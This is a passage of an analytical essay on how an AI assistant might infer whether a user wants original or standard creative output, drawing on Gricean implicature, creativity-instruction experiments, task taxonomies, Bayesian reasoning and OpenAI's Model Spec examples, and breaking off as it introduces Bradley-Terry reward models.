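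Grice explained such cases by assuming that people in conversation normally cooperate. Under his cooperative principle, each speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He spelled this out in four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say nothing they believe to be false or lack evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

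A listener must be able to work out an implicature from these assumptions. Blome-Tillmann, in *Conversational Implicatures (and How to Spot Them)*, goes through one of Grice's examples, in which a driver asks where to get petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage around the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the garage were closed. The passer-by seems cooperative and has done nothing to stop the driver from assuming it is open, so the driver can conclude that the passer-by means the garage has petrol to sell. Grice didn't claim that listeners go through these steps, only that they could.

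A speaker must also be able to cancel an implicature without contradiction. The passer-by can add "but it's closed at this time of day", whereas nobody can sensibly say "John is a bachelor, but he is married". Context can cancel an implicature too. If the driver had asked for directions to the church, the same remark about the garage wouldn't imply anything about petrol. Blome-Tillmann points out that Grice used cancellation as a test to rule out implicatures. If a speaker can't cancel something, it is probably part of what the words mean. But speakers can also cancel many things that were never implicatures, such as a listener's habits and assumptions.

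### A poem about a kitchen

Suppose a user types "write me a poem about my grandmother's kitchen". Strictly, Grice's definition doesn't apply, because it covers only statements and this is an instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry treats the two as similar in many important ways, and Grice himself wrote that his maxims needed broadening to cover attempts to direct other people's actions. With that extension, an assistant could reason as follows:

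1. The user has asked me to write a poem about their own grandmother's kitchen.
2. I have no reason to doubt that the user is cooperating, so the details they gave should matter to the result.
3. A stock poem, with its warm bread and worn apron, would suit anyone's grandmother.
4. The user would have had little reason to ask for a poem about this kitchen unless they thought a stock poem wouldn't do.
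5. The user knows that I can work this out and has done nothing to stop me.
6. So the user means that they don't want a stock poem.

The request "write me a poem" at most implies that the poem shouldn't be a stock one, because the user can add "a standard one is fine" without contradiction. Context can also cancel the implication, for example if the user has just explained that they are collecting clichés for a writing class. Adding "but copy it out of a book" sounds much odder. "Write" here already means "compose", so the request arguably rules out a copied poem by its literal meaning.

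Step 4 is the weak step, because a user who would be delighted with warm bread and a worn apron, as long as grandmother's name appeared somewhere, would have typed the same words. Critics of Grice also object that his reasoning would justify inferences nobody makes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do, supposedly because the speaker could have said "all". But the speaker could also have said "several", and nobody concludes that several athletes don't smoke. Similar reasoning would show that our user doesn't want rhyme, since a user who wanted rhyme could have asked for it. The derivation about stock poems is convincing mainly because we already believed that people who ask for poems want fresh ones.

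The linguist Laurence Horn, however, proposed a rule that a plain expression tends to suggest the stereotypical case, and a roundabout one something unusual. "She stopped the machine" suggests that she did it in the usual way, while "she got the machine to stop" suggests that she didn't. "Write me a poem" is a plain request, so it should suggest the usual sort of poem. One could answer that the usual way to write someone a poem is to make up a new one. The rule also has exceptions, since "adult female horse" suggests nothing that "mare" doesn't. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that a bare request conveys originality by itself.

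### Three accounts of the expectation

According to the implicature account, the expectation is part of what the user means:

1. The user intends the assistant to understand that a stock poem won't do.
2. The assistant can work this out from the request and from what both of them know.
3. A speaker who intends something, leaves it unsaid and makes it possible to work out has implied it.
4. So the user has implied it, and an assistant that writes a stock poem has misunderstood.

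According to the genre account, the expectation belongs to the activity, and nobody has to intend it:

1. Some activities have rules or customs that require work to be new in some respect.
2. These rules apply to everyone who takes part, including people who haven't thought about them.
3. The request is for work of that kind.
4. So the work should be new in that respect, whatever the user had in mind.

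A contest entry and a thesis are the clearest cases. The University of Melbourne's *Plagiarism and originality* page tells students that copying and paraphrasing are not wrong in themselves but become plagiarism without proper acknowledgment. It also counts submitting one's own essay again for another subject as plagiarism. Few people would guess that rule from the words "write an essay", and it adds the student's own earlier coursework to the reference set. Such rules can change. The philosopher Brook Sadler argues that objections to plagiarism depend on a particular understanding of authorship and originality, and considers whether new technologies will displace that understanding, though she still regards plagiarism by students as deceptive and unfair.

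The third premise is the weakest part of the genre account. A request for a poem about a grandmother's kitchen doesn't specify whether the poem should be a lyric, where readers expect a fresh image, or greeting-card verse, where they expect a familiar one, such as warm bread.

According to the preference account, the user has no expectation until they see the output:

1. When making the request, the user has no view on whether the poem should be new.
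2. On seeing a cliché, the user dislikes it and would choose something fresher.
3. A helpful assistant tries to provide what the user would choose.
4. So the assistant has a reason to avoid the cliché, although the user neither meant nor assumed anything about it.

If a user's expectation forms only after they read the poem, the model has to predict it, because there was no expectation to infer beforehand. That prediction can be wrong in either direction. For example, someone may ask for a striking eulogy and realize after reading it that they prefer the familiar words.

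Each account may be true of different people. A poet who types the request probably means to rule out clichés, a student entering a contest is subject to its rules without thinking about them, and someone who has never commissioned a poem may find out what they wanted only when they read one.

### Meanings and wants

The main objection to the implicature account is that many users don't intend to communicate anything about originality, and an implicature requires that intention. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, defends this requirement and discusses a case invented by the philosopher Jennifer Saul. A professor believes that Felix, a good philosopher, is applying for a job as a typist, and writes a reference that mentions only his typing and regular attendance. Felix has actually applied for a philosophy job, and the hiring committee concludes that he is bad at philosophy.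 The committee's reasoning is sensible, but the professor didn't mean to suggest this, so Bianchi denies that there was an implicature. An assistant makes the same mistake as the committee if it infers that a user meant "not a stock poem" when the user never considered the matter, even if the user likes the poem.

A defender of the implicature account can reply that intentions needn't be conscious. People imply things automatically, as they do much else that takes skill, so a user might mean "not a stock one" without putting it into words. More boldly, the defender can redefine implicature. Bianchi describes a normative view, which she attributes to Saul among others, on which an implicature is whatever the listener may rightfully infer, whether or not the speaker intended it. But this makes the implicature account very similar to the genre account, and it still leaves open whether "not a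 stock poem" is a rightful inference.

A more practical reply is that an assistant serves what people want as well as what they mean. A diner who orders soup doesn't mean "in a clean bowl", but the waiter should still bring a clean one. Anthropic's "background desiderata", the standards users might not think to mention, are wants of this kind. Grice also allowed for aesthetic and social maxims alongside his own, and these would apply to the assistant's responses, so a dull poem can be a poor contribution even if the user implied nothing about dullness.

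This reply makes the implicature account less important, but acting on supposed wants is risky. Bianchi stresses that speakers can't imply something just by intending it, because the listener has to be able to work it out. There is no similar limit on what a person might like, so an assistant that acts on supposed wants can justify almost any embellishment. It should therefore give up a guess about wants more readily than a reading of what the user meant. Under OpenAI's 2025 ranking, "not a stock one" would have user-level authority if the user meant it. If the user would merely like something fresher, that preference would be closer to the guideline "Be creative", which a contextual hint can override.

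### What evidence would support each account

To support the implicature account, researchers would have to ask users what they meant before showing them any output, since a user who has just read a bad poem may misremember their original meaning. They could ask whether a stock poem would show that the request had been misunderstood or would only disappoint the user, and check whether other people read the request the same way.

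The genre account predicts that the expectation changes with the activity even when the wording doesn't. A user who mentions a poetry contest should expect something fresher than one who mentions a greeting card, and written rules would be good evidence of that expectation even if users had never read them. The preference account predicts that users will be undecided beforehand but will choose the fresher of two poems fairly consistently when they see both.

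Preference data can't show which account is right, because a user who meant "not a stock poem" when asking and a user who only realizes they wanted that on reading a stock detail like "apron" will pick the same poem.

### What changes when someone says "be creative"

Psychologists have run something close to a test of the implicature account, though for other reasons. Participants in these experiments receive a request and, like the assistant, have to decide what the person making it wants. The experimenters score originality but tell only some participants that they are looking for it. If a bare request already conveys a wish for originality, adding "be creative" should change little.

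*Effects of Explicit Instruction to “Be Creative” Across Domains and Cultures* (Chen, Kasof and colleagues, 2005) describes a classic 1975 experiment in which David Harrington asked 105 men to think of uses for common objects such as a newspaper, a cork and a button. He told about half of them to be creative, and they came up with significantly more creative uses than the rest.

Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, mostly agree. *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance* (Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2019) combined 165 effects from 38 studies. Explicit instructions raised overall creative performance by 0.26 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's scores normally vary, and originality by 0.83. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of 0.83 puts the average instructed person above roughly 80% of people who weren't instructed.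 The number of ideas hardly changed (0.02). *The power of the “be creative” instruction* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) found a larger overall effect (0.69), a similar effect on originality (0.79), and no significant effect on the number of ideas.

Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated 25 of the 38 studies behind these averages as weak and only two as strong. They also found signs that studies with large effects on originality were more likely to be published. Individual effects ranged from −8.68 to 9.69 standard deviations, and the extremes are hard to believe as effects of test instructions. When they removed the outliers for originality one by one, the average stayed between 0.70 and 0.74, so a few extreme results don't explain it.

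In *What Should People Be Told When They Take a Divergent Thinking Test?*, Acar, Runco and Park (2020) analyzed 204 effects from 31 studies. They found that adding "be creative" to a request for many ideas improved performance by 0.24, while instructions to be original made no significant difference (−0.16). Both figures are for performance on the tests in general, so the second doesn't rule out a gain in originality. If people told to be original gave fewer but more original answers, the two changes could cancel out.

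Acar and colleagues' comparison also shows why these experiments are a poor test of how people respond when they aren't told what is wanted. Most instructions for such tests explicitly ask for as many ideas as possible. The men in Harrington's control group got an instruction of this kind, so they had been asked for quantity rather than originality. In *Ready, set, create* (2014), people did one task with instructions to be creative and another with instructions to produce as many ideas as they could. They had better ideas, but fewer of them, when told to be creative. Part of the "be creative" effect may therefore come from removing a demand for quantity. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since in the two meta-analyses that counted ideas, the groups told to be creative produced about as many on average as the others.

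Chen and colleagues' own experiment comes closer to comparing a stated wish for creativity with no mention of it. They gave 248 American and 278 Chinese students a set of creative tasks. Half of the students read instructions that stressed creativity, and for the other half the researchers removed every reference to it. For example, "Writing Creative Poetry" became "The Poetry of Your Mind". The table gives the share of the variation in creativity scores that the instruction accounted for.

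| Task | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| Writing a story | 1% |
| Designing a chair from given shapes | 1% |
| Writing titles for photographs | 3% |
| Drawings titled "person", "dream" and so on | 4% |
| Writing short poems | 5% to 7% |
| Dividing a square marked with nine dots | 10% |
| Cutting up rectangles | 21% |
| Drawings titled "circle", "triangle" and so on | 30% |

Chen and colleagues argue that students already know a story should be creative, so telling them adds little, whereas few people would think to draw a creative circle unless asked. One would expect this pattern if some requests carry an unstated expectation of originality and others don't. It fits the genre account at least as well as the implicature account, since the students could have followed what they had learned about stories without thinking about what the experimenter meant.

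Perhaps, however, the figure for stories is low because the students tried harder to be original and couldn't manage it in 15 minutes. Their grammar is some evidence of this, since the instruction accounted for 4% of the variation in how grammatical the stories were, and the students who received it did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that these students were trying, and failing, to be creative through vague writing and broken rules. If so, the instruction did change what they were trying to do, and the bare request hadn't fully conveyed the expectation of originality.

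The instruction raised creativity more in poems than in stories. For poems with ordinary titles such as "Hope", the increase was about 0.6 standard deviations among the Americans and 0.4 among the Chinese students. Chen and colleagues had expected odd titles such as "Ear" to act as a hint and make the instruction less necessary, but the gain was about the same with those titles. They suggest that implicit requests for creativity may generally be ineffective. An assistant that wrote a stock poem about a kitchen would have missed the expectation much as many of these students did.

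Even a large gain wouldn't refute the implicature account, because an instruction can do more than tell people what is wanted. Runco, Illies and Reiter-Palmon (2005), in *Explicit Instructions to Be Creative and Original*, compared different kinds of instruction among 211 college students. Telling students how to find original ideas, such as by looking for ones nobody else would think of, had a stronger effect than only naming originality as the goal. So some people who know what the experimenter wants still do better with advice. Stating the wish may also make them try harder. And on Bianchi's view, a speaker can imply something the listener doesn't notice, so even if the students missed the wish, it could still have been implied.

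A better test would add a third group that is told a standard poem is fine. If people infer a wish for originality from a bare request, those given only the request should write much more original poems than the third group. If both groups write equally conventional poems, these participants did not infer that wish.

### What handing over a poem implies

Grice's reasoning also applies when the assistant delivers the work. Suppose it replies "Here's your poem" and names no source. The user asked it to write a poem and would want to know if it had copied one instead, so a cooperative assistant would have disclosed any copying. The user can therefore conclude that the poem isn't a copy. The assistant could cancel this implication by adding "I found it in an old anthology".

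This derivation is stronger than the one about the user's request because it rests on a single, conspicuous omission. People expect anyone who hands over someone else's poem to name the poet, but they don't expect users to specify how original a poem should be. Grice's analogy for Quality also fits. He wrote that someone helping him bake a cake should hand him sugar, not salt, and a real spoon, not a trick one made of rubber. A copied poem is a genuine poem, and may well be better than anything the assistant would have written, so it resembles the rubber spoon only in not being a genuine answer to "write me".

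A language model may not intend to communicate anything, so it is debatable whether it can imply anything in Grice's strict sense. The user's inference doesn't depend on the answer. Plagiarism Today's *Why We Need to Reframe The Plagiarism Conversation* describes a "presumption of originality" that applies whenever someone turns in or publishes a piece, so that "I didn't say it was mine" is no defense. This applies the genre account to the person who delivers the work.

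What a user may presume about originality depends on the request. If they ask for a new poem, they may presume that the assistant didn't copy it, but not that every comparison in it is new. A user who asks for the usual wording of an indemnity clause will assume nearly the opposite, that the assistant has supplied standard wording. An assistant that improvises the clause without saying so misleads the user as much as one that presents an old poem as new.

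An honest assistant should therefore speak up when it knows that the user's natural conclusion is false. It should name the source of a poem that it quotes or closely adapts, and point out where a clause departs from the standard one. This is harder when the assistant doesn't know. A model may reproduce a stanza from its training data without recognizing it, and so mislead the user without deceiving them, as Felix's professor did with the committee. An honest assistant can't be required to guarantee originality, but it must not claim more than it has checked, for example by calling a research idea new without having looked for earlier versions.

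A warning about possible copying under every birthday verse would break Grice's rule against saying more than the purpose requires. Such a warning is more useful when the user will pass the work on. A user who enters the kitchen poem in a contest leads the judges to assume it is original, just as the assistant led the user to assume it. If a stanza turns out to come from a published poem, the judges will hold the user responsible, even though the user had no reason to suspect it and might have checked if the assistant had mentioned the risk.

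## Inferring the expectation from the request and its context

An assistant can't observe what a user expects, so it has to infer this from the request and its context. The most obvious evidence is the type of task. Someone who asks for a riddle twice will want a different one the second time, but a factual question like "what is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" doesn't call for an original answer.

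In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) study homogenization, the tendency of one model or many to give nearly the same answer to an open request. They sort requests into eight types, and argue that sameness is a fault in some types but what the user needs in others, and that what counts as a different answer also depends on the type.

| Type of task | Example | What makes two answers meaningfully different |
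|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing, since the answers should agree |
| Many correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | Another option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors 196 has | Another method |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Another method or solution |
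| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Other creative elements, such as plot, tone or theme |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Another viewpoint |

A new proof of a known theorem belongs in the fourth row.

To check these definitions against people's judgment, Jain and colleagues showed 22 professional annotators 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half judged whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half judged the same pairs using the definition for that type of task. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so people who had never seen the definitions mostly drew the same distinctions. The researchers excluded problems with one solution from these results because several annotators didn't know enough mathematics to compare the methods.

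People agreed least about creative writing, the type most relevant to originality. Annotators working without the definitions agreed with each other 74% of the time on creative writing and 99% on questions with one correct answer. The correlation between the two groups fell to 0.61 for creative writing. Each type had only 15 pairs, so these figures are rough.

The annotators judged whether two answers differed but were not asked whether a user would want them to differ, so that part of the taxonomy rests on the researchers' own reading of each task. That part also concerns diversity rather than originality. For example, GPT-4o's riddles about footsteps (the more you take, the more you leave behind) and about a map with cities but no houses are clearly different and both got top marks for quality, but both are old.

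### Telling a model what kind of difference matters

Jain and colleagues then used the taxonomy to change how models answer. A model first sorted the request into one of the eight types. It answered once as usual and was then asked four times for another answer, each time with an instruction suited to the type. The instruction for creative writing was to change elements such as tone, genre and point of view, while the instruction for a question with one correct answer was to keep the answer the same. The table shows how many of five answers were meaningfully different, first when the model answered five separate times without these instructions (at temperature 1.0) and then with them.

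| Model | One correct answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.11, then 1.06 | 1.40, then 3.31 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.28, then 1.08 | 1.47, then 4.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.55, then 1.06 | 1.87, then 3.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45, then 1.55 | 2.22, then 4.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.68, then 1.57 | 2.51, then 2.04 |

The three commercial models became more varied on creative writing and more consistent on factual questions, which is presumably what most users would want. Part of the gain on creative writing came from seeing the earlier answers. When asked only for "a different response", GPT-4o gave 2.44 distinct pieces of creative writing. But with that general instruction it also gave 2.19 different answers to questions with one correct answer, so the specific instructions did more than add variety.

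The improvement on factual questions is smaller than it looks. Most of those questions came from a test designed to be hard for leading models, and a model that gives two different answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. Telling it to keep its answer the same removes the inconsistency, but it may repeat its first mistake. When the researchers checked accuracy separately, their methods often maintained it and sometimes improved it.

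Mistral became less varied on creative writing, possibly because it often misjudged the type of task. In Jain and colleagues' tests, the two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, agreed with the researchers' classification on 46% (Mistral) and 56% (Llama) of requests. The commercial models agreed with it on 82% (GPT-4o), 84% (Gemini) and 86% (Claude). Both open-weight models were small and date from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026. The classification is fairly clear to people. Two of the researchers independently labeled about 200 of the requests and disagreed on 11.

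Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a request can fit several types or none. When they matched their taxonomy to a published breakdown of how people use ChatGPT, the "writing" group fit three of the eight types, because it includes translation and editing as well as fiction.

### The aim behind the task

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of variation in a model's answers depends on what the task is for. When the aim is factual accuracy, variation is error. It is valuable when the aim is to be useful or interesting to the user, as in brainstorming. When the aim is to represent people fairly, a lack of variation is a failure, because the model keeps describing the same majority group. For safety, consistency is good, because the model should refuse a dangerous request however someone phrases it.

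One request can have several of these aims. Dhingra gives the example of a user who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. The facts about drug interactions and the warnings about dangerous doses should be the same every time, but the user also benefits from seeing a range of treatments. Similarly, a wedding toast should follow a familiar order but tell new stories.

Dhingra also notes exceptions within each aim. A recommendation is meant to be useful, but it should stay close to what the user already likes. Someone who asks for a film may want one they haven't seen that is much like their favorites, so the assistant has to choose a familiar genre but a title that is new to them.

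The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. It improves on a list of task types by treating each part of an answer separately. But it still assigns aims to tasks, and two users can bring different aims to the same task. A poem for an office birthday card and a poem for a contest are both creative writing, and both are meant to please their readers. The cliché "another year older, another year wiser" will satisfy the colleagues signing the card but not the contest judges.

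### Other cues

The first place to look for more evidence is the wording of the request. "Come up with a slogan" suggests that the user wants something new. In "What's the force majeure clause for a lease?", the word "the" suggests that a standard clause exists. Naming a genre can also signal that the user wants something conventional. People enjoy dad jokes, for example, partly because they can see the pun coming.

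Models already pick up some of these signals. To grade answers, Jain and colleagues had models write a checklist for each request. For "Tell me a dad joke", Claude 4 Sonnet's checklist required a typical dad joke but didn't require a new one. For a five-sentence story about a boy and his dog, GPT-4o's checklist required the story to avoid overused clichés, which the user hadn't mentioned. For a four-line love poem, Gemini 2.5 Flash's checklist required only a poem, a theme of love and four lines. A different model wrote each checklist, so the differences may come from the models rather than the requests.

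Purpose and audience can matter more than the task. A parent who asks for a bedtime story for a three-year-old may need one that is almost the same as last night's, because the child will object to changes. The same parent, asking for a story to submit to a magazine, needs one the editor hasn't read.

Material the user supplies can be either a model to follow or a list of things to avoid. Someone who pastes in three old newsletters and asks for a fourth probably wants the same format and tone with different news. But someone who pastes in 20 company names and asks for another is showing the assistant which names to avoid.

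Earlier rejections are stronger evidence because they come from this user and concern this task. If the user has turned down two names as "a bit generic", the assistant should take more risks with the next one, or fewer if the complaint was that they were "too clever". A rejection without a reason is harder to interpret, since the user may just have disliked the sound of the name.

Whether a repeated request calls for a new answer depends partly on what the user is asking for. A user who types "tell me a joke" for the fifth time wants a new joke, but one who asks again for the definition of "escrow" wants the same definition, perhaps in simpler words, and would worry if it changed. Timing also matters, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) advises assuming, when plausible, that earlier context still applies, while considering how much time has passed between messages.

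Finally, the assistant can narrow down what users want from the product it runs in. Someone who asks for "a termination letter" in a legal drafting tool wants standard wording, while someone who asks for one in an app for crime novelists might want a plot device. When software will use the output directly, OpenAI wants the assistant to follow the requested content and format exactly, and to go ahead even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. An inventive product description might please a shopkeeper who reads it in a chat window, but could cause trouble if a program inserts 4,000 such descriptions into a catalogue.

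### Weighing the cues

These cues often conflict, so the assistant needs a way to combine them. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a user wants something new after the assistant notices a cue:

P(new | cue) = P(cue | new) × P(new) / [P(cue | new) × P(new) + P(cue | standard) × P(standard)]

P(new) is the probability, before seeing the cue, that the user wants something new. P(cue | new) is how often users who want something new give that cue, and P(cue | standard) is how often users who want the standard thing give it.

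Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem for a colleague, and the assistant starts at even odds, so P(new) is 0.5. The user adds that it is "for the office card". Say that 20% of users who want a new poem would mention an office card, and 50% of those who want a standard one would. These numbers, like the rest in this example, are only illustrative. The probability that the user wants something new falls to

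0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29

Then the user mentions that "she has read every card poem going". Perhaps 40% of users who want a new poem would say something like this, but only 5% of those who want a standard one. Starting from 0.29, the probability rises to

0.4 × 0.29 / (0.4 × 0.29 + 0.05 × 0.71) ≈ 0.76

The remark about card poems has more influence than the mention of the card because one kind of user is eight times as likely as the other to make the remark, but only two and a half times as likely to mention the card. The remark also supplies the reference set, which is the verses in birthday cards. The poem has to differ from those, but it can still rhyme, and it doesn't need to impress a poetry editor.

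The 5% covers the other possibility, that the colleague has read every card poem because she loves them. If that were more common, say 20%, the probability would reach only about 0.44.

The calculation also assumes that each cue adds new information. If the user goes on to say that the whole team will sign the card, the assistant learns almost nothing, because teams usually sign office cards. If the assistant counted this as a second cue as strong as "for the office card" and applied it right after the first, it would wrongly lower the probability again, from 0.29 to 0.14.

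The starting probability is also a guess. OpenAI wants the assistant to assume, unless it has other evidence, that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person. That is a sensible starting point, but users can be divided in what they want. If half of the people who ask for a birthday poem want a fresh one and half want a familiar one, nobody has the average preference, and a mildly unusual poem might satisfy neither group.

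### How sure the assistant should be

The assistant still has to decide what to write, and that depends on how bad each error would be. Let p be the probability that the user wants something new, m the cost of a missed expectation, and u the cost of unwanted originality. Then

expected cost of a standard poem = p × m

expected cost of a new poem = (1 − p) × u

The new poem has the lower expected cost when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × u, which is the same as

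p > u / (u + m)

If the penalty is 1 for unwanted originality and 2 for a missed expectation, the assistant should write something new when the probability that the user expects originality is above 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. It should therefore write something new at 0.5, its estimate before hearing about the card. At 0.29 it should narrowly prefer a standard verse, and at 0.76 it should clearly prefer a new one.

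The threshold can be very different for other requests. If an unwanted inventive indemnity clause would harm the user 50 times as much as an unwanted standard one, the assistant should improvise only when it is more than 98% sure that the user wants that. If an old research idea would harm a doctoral student who needs a new one 20 times as much as an unnecessarily unusual idea would harm a student who doesn't, the assistant should look for something new whenever the probability that the student needs it is above about 5%. An assistant can therefore be right to act against the more likely expectation, such as by writing a standard clause for a user who probably wants a new one or looking for a new research idea for a student who probably doesn't need one.

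### Why silence has no fixed meaning

The most common cue is that the user says nothing about originality. How much the assistant can infer from this depends on what else the user might have said and what they expect the assistant to do.

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, makes this precise by turning Grice's idea of a cooperative speaker into probabilities. *On the Same Wavelength* (2025) gives the equations in a form that applies here. In them, s is what the speaker wants to convey, u is what the speaker says, and u′ stands for each thing the speaker could have said:

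Literal listener: L₀(s | u) is proportional to P(s) if u is literally true of s, and is 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(u | s) = L₀(s | u) / the sum of L₀(s | u′) over all u′

Pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) is proportional to S₁(u | s) × P(s)

The literal listener takes words at face value. The speaker tends to choose words that the literal listener would understand correctly. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to infer what such a speaker wanted. The full model can also penalize some phrases more than others and vary how carefully the speaker chooses.

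Suppose a user is equally likely to want a new poem or a standard one, and can type "a poem", "an original poem" or "a standard poem". A literal listener assigns a probability of 0.5 to each wish after hearing "a poem", and is certain after either of the other requests. For a user who wants a new poem, the three phrases therefore score 0.5, 1 and 0. If users choose phrases in proportion to these scores, this user types "a poem" a third of the time. So does a user who wants a standard poem, so a pragmatic listener who hears "a poem" still assigns a probability of 0.5 to each wish.

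If hardly anyone thinks of typing "a standard poem", that phrase can be removed from the list. A user who wants a standard poem then always types the bare request, while one who wants a new poem still does so a third of the time. The probability that the same bare request comes from someone who wants a new poem drops to (1/3) / (1/3 + 1), or 0.25.

Users' experience of assistants has a similar effect. Suppose "a standard poem" is back on the list, and users have learned that assistants are bland and treat only one bare request in ten as a wish for something new. A user who wants a new poem can't rely on the bare request, so they type it only 9% of the time (0.1 / 1.1) and usually say "original". A user who wants a standard poem types it 47% of the time (0.9 / 1.9). The bare request is now evidence against a wish for originality, and the probability of that wish falls to 0.16. If users instead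 expected assistants to be inventive nine times out of ten, the same calculation would give 0.84.

An assistant can't learn once and for all what a request that doesn't mention originality means, because the meaning changes as users adapt to the assistant. If a company makes its assistant more original, users who want fresh work will gradually stop asking for it, and those who want standard work will start saying so. Requests collected from users of the old assistant would then mislead anyone training the next one. New users make this harder because they don't yet know how the assistant behaves, so when they don't state a preference, it means something different than when a regular user doesn't.

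The model also assumes that the user chose the bare request over the alternatives. A user who hasn't thought about originality made no such choice, so the assistant can't infer from their silence what they will like when they see it.

Even if the model describes people's reasoning well, building it into an assistant may not improve the assistant's understanding. *On the Same Wavelength* tested this with a party game in which one player gives a clue to a number on a scale between two opposites, and the other guesses the number. For example, on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), a player who had to convey 70 gave the clue "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The researchers collected clues and guesses from 708 people and tested language models in both roles.

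Without any help, the largest models guessed nearly as accurately as people. Adding the rational speech act equations did not significantly change how accurately they guessed, but it clearly improved the clues they gave. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. Guessing a number on a scale is also much simpler than inferring a wish that the user may not have thought about, so these results are evidence about a related ability.

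The models' guesses also varied less than people's, tending to cluster on a few numbers for a clue where people gave a wide range. An assistant with the same tendency would be too sure of what a user wanted and would too rarely ask for clarification.

### Guessing, offering both, or asking

Asking also carries a loss, since the user has to read and answer the question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when this loss is smaller than the expected loss of the assistant's best guess. With the values above, the best guess for the office card at 0.29 is a standard verse, with an expected loss of about 0.57. At 0.76 it is a new poem, with an expected loss of about 0.24. A question with a loss of 0.4 would therefore be worth asking only in the first case.

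The assistant could also write one standard poem and one new one. For a birthday card, this is probably better than guessing or asking, since a second four-line verse takes only a few seconds to read. It also helps users who find out what they want only when they see it, since they couldn't have answered a question about it. It works less well for long outputs, because few people would read two versions of a 40-page report, or for users who have asked for one answer. For example, one request in Jain and colleagues' collection is from a parent who wants a single name for their son because several options make them anxious.

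OpenAI similarly asks the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and to try to fill gaps from context before asking. The assistant should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. If a question would be trivial, it can state its assumption and let the user correct it. For example, if a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and say that it can cover another Rochester. OpenAI considers it a violation to ask which city the user means.

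OpenAI reaches the opposite verdict when a user asks for help writing a Valentine's Day card to their husband. In the approved response, the assistant asks whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mix, and whether the user wants to mention any special memories or qualities. The response marked as a violation is a finished card about love as a guiding light, addressed to "[Husband's Name]". OpenAI comments that a completely generic card "would not really advance the conversation".

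OpenAI assumes this user wants something original, so the assistant asks for the details it needs to write the card, not whether it should be original. This is reasonable because the card should be new to one husband, and the details that would make it so are mostly in the user's memory. Without them, the card would still be generic to him, even if it contained a metaphor for marriage that no poet had used.

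It is less clear that the assistant should ask before writing anything. OpenAI recommends asking questions and starting work at the same time when possible. A short draft with a gap for a shared memory would show the user what kind of detail helps, and would be enough for someone who has five minutes before dinner. Under the approved response, that person has to answer two questions first. A better argument for asking first is that a draft can anchor the user, who may fill in the gap and accept stock phrases like "guiding light" around it.

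OpenAI's later product changes suggest that users tire of some kinds of follow-up. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasing phrases such as "If you want…". That month it also introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan before it answers so the user can redirect it partway through. For a long piece of writing, a line in that plan such as "I'll avoid the usual structure" would show the user that the assistant has guessed they want something original, without making them answer a question.

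### Whether OpenAI infers too much

In the bakery example, OpenAI infers more from less evidence. A plain tweet announcing 40% off for Mother's Day counts as a violation. The approved response offers three versions, none of them plain, and introduces each with a condition such as "if you're looking for something a little cheeky". It ends by asking whether the user wants to include anything about their brand.

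OpenAI has a good argument for expecting more than a restatement. The user's request already contains the whole plain tweet, so getting it back would add almost nothing. Promotional tweets compete for attention, so a fresh one is more useful to the bakery, whether or not the owner thought about it. Offering three versions with conditions attached is also an easy way to deal with uncertainty about tone.

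But some people would gain from the plain version. An owner writing in a second language may want to know that the sentence is correct, and one who has posted in the same dry style for years may want to keep that style. Either would have typed the same request. Adding the plain tweet as a fourth option would have given the other users only one more short line to read, so there seems to be little reason to leave it out. The plain tweet is a weak answer on its own, but "violation" seems too strong for an accurate tweet that does what the user asked.

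The approved tweets also add details the user didn't provide. One advertises cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, although the user never said what the bakery sells, and urges customers to come before it runs out. In all three, the discount applies today, which is wrong if the owner wants to announce it on Thursday or run it all weekend. Under OpenAI's own section on accuracy, the assistant should omit a detail that it is unsure of and doesn't need. An owner who doesn't sell cronuts would have to notice the mistake before posting, or explain it to customers afterwards.

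These additions are unwanted originality that comes from treating a wish for fresher wording as permission to change the content. The second approved tweet mostly avoids this. It compares the pastries to a mother's love, keeps the 40%, and names no products, so the only new content is the word "today"; the rest is new wording.

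## What preference data records about originality

Preference data records which response a rater chose, but not what the user was hoping for. This omission affects the reward model and, through it, the assistant.

### From choices to a reward

Developers usually train the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y to a request x a score r(x, y), and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people choose one response over the other:

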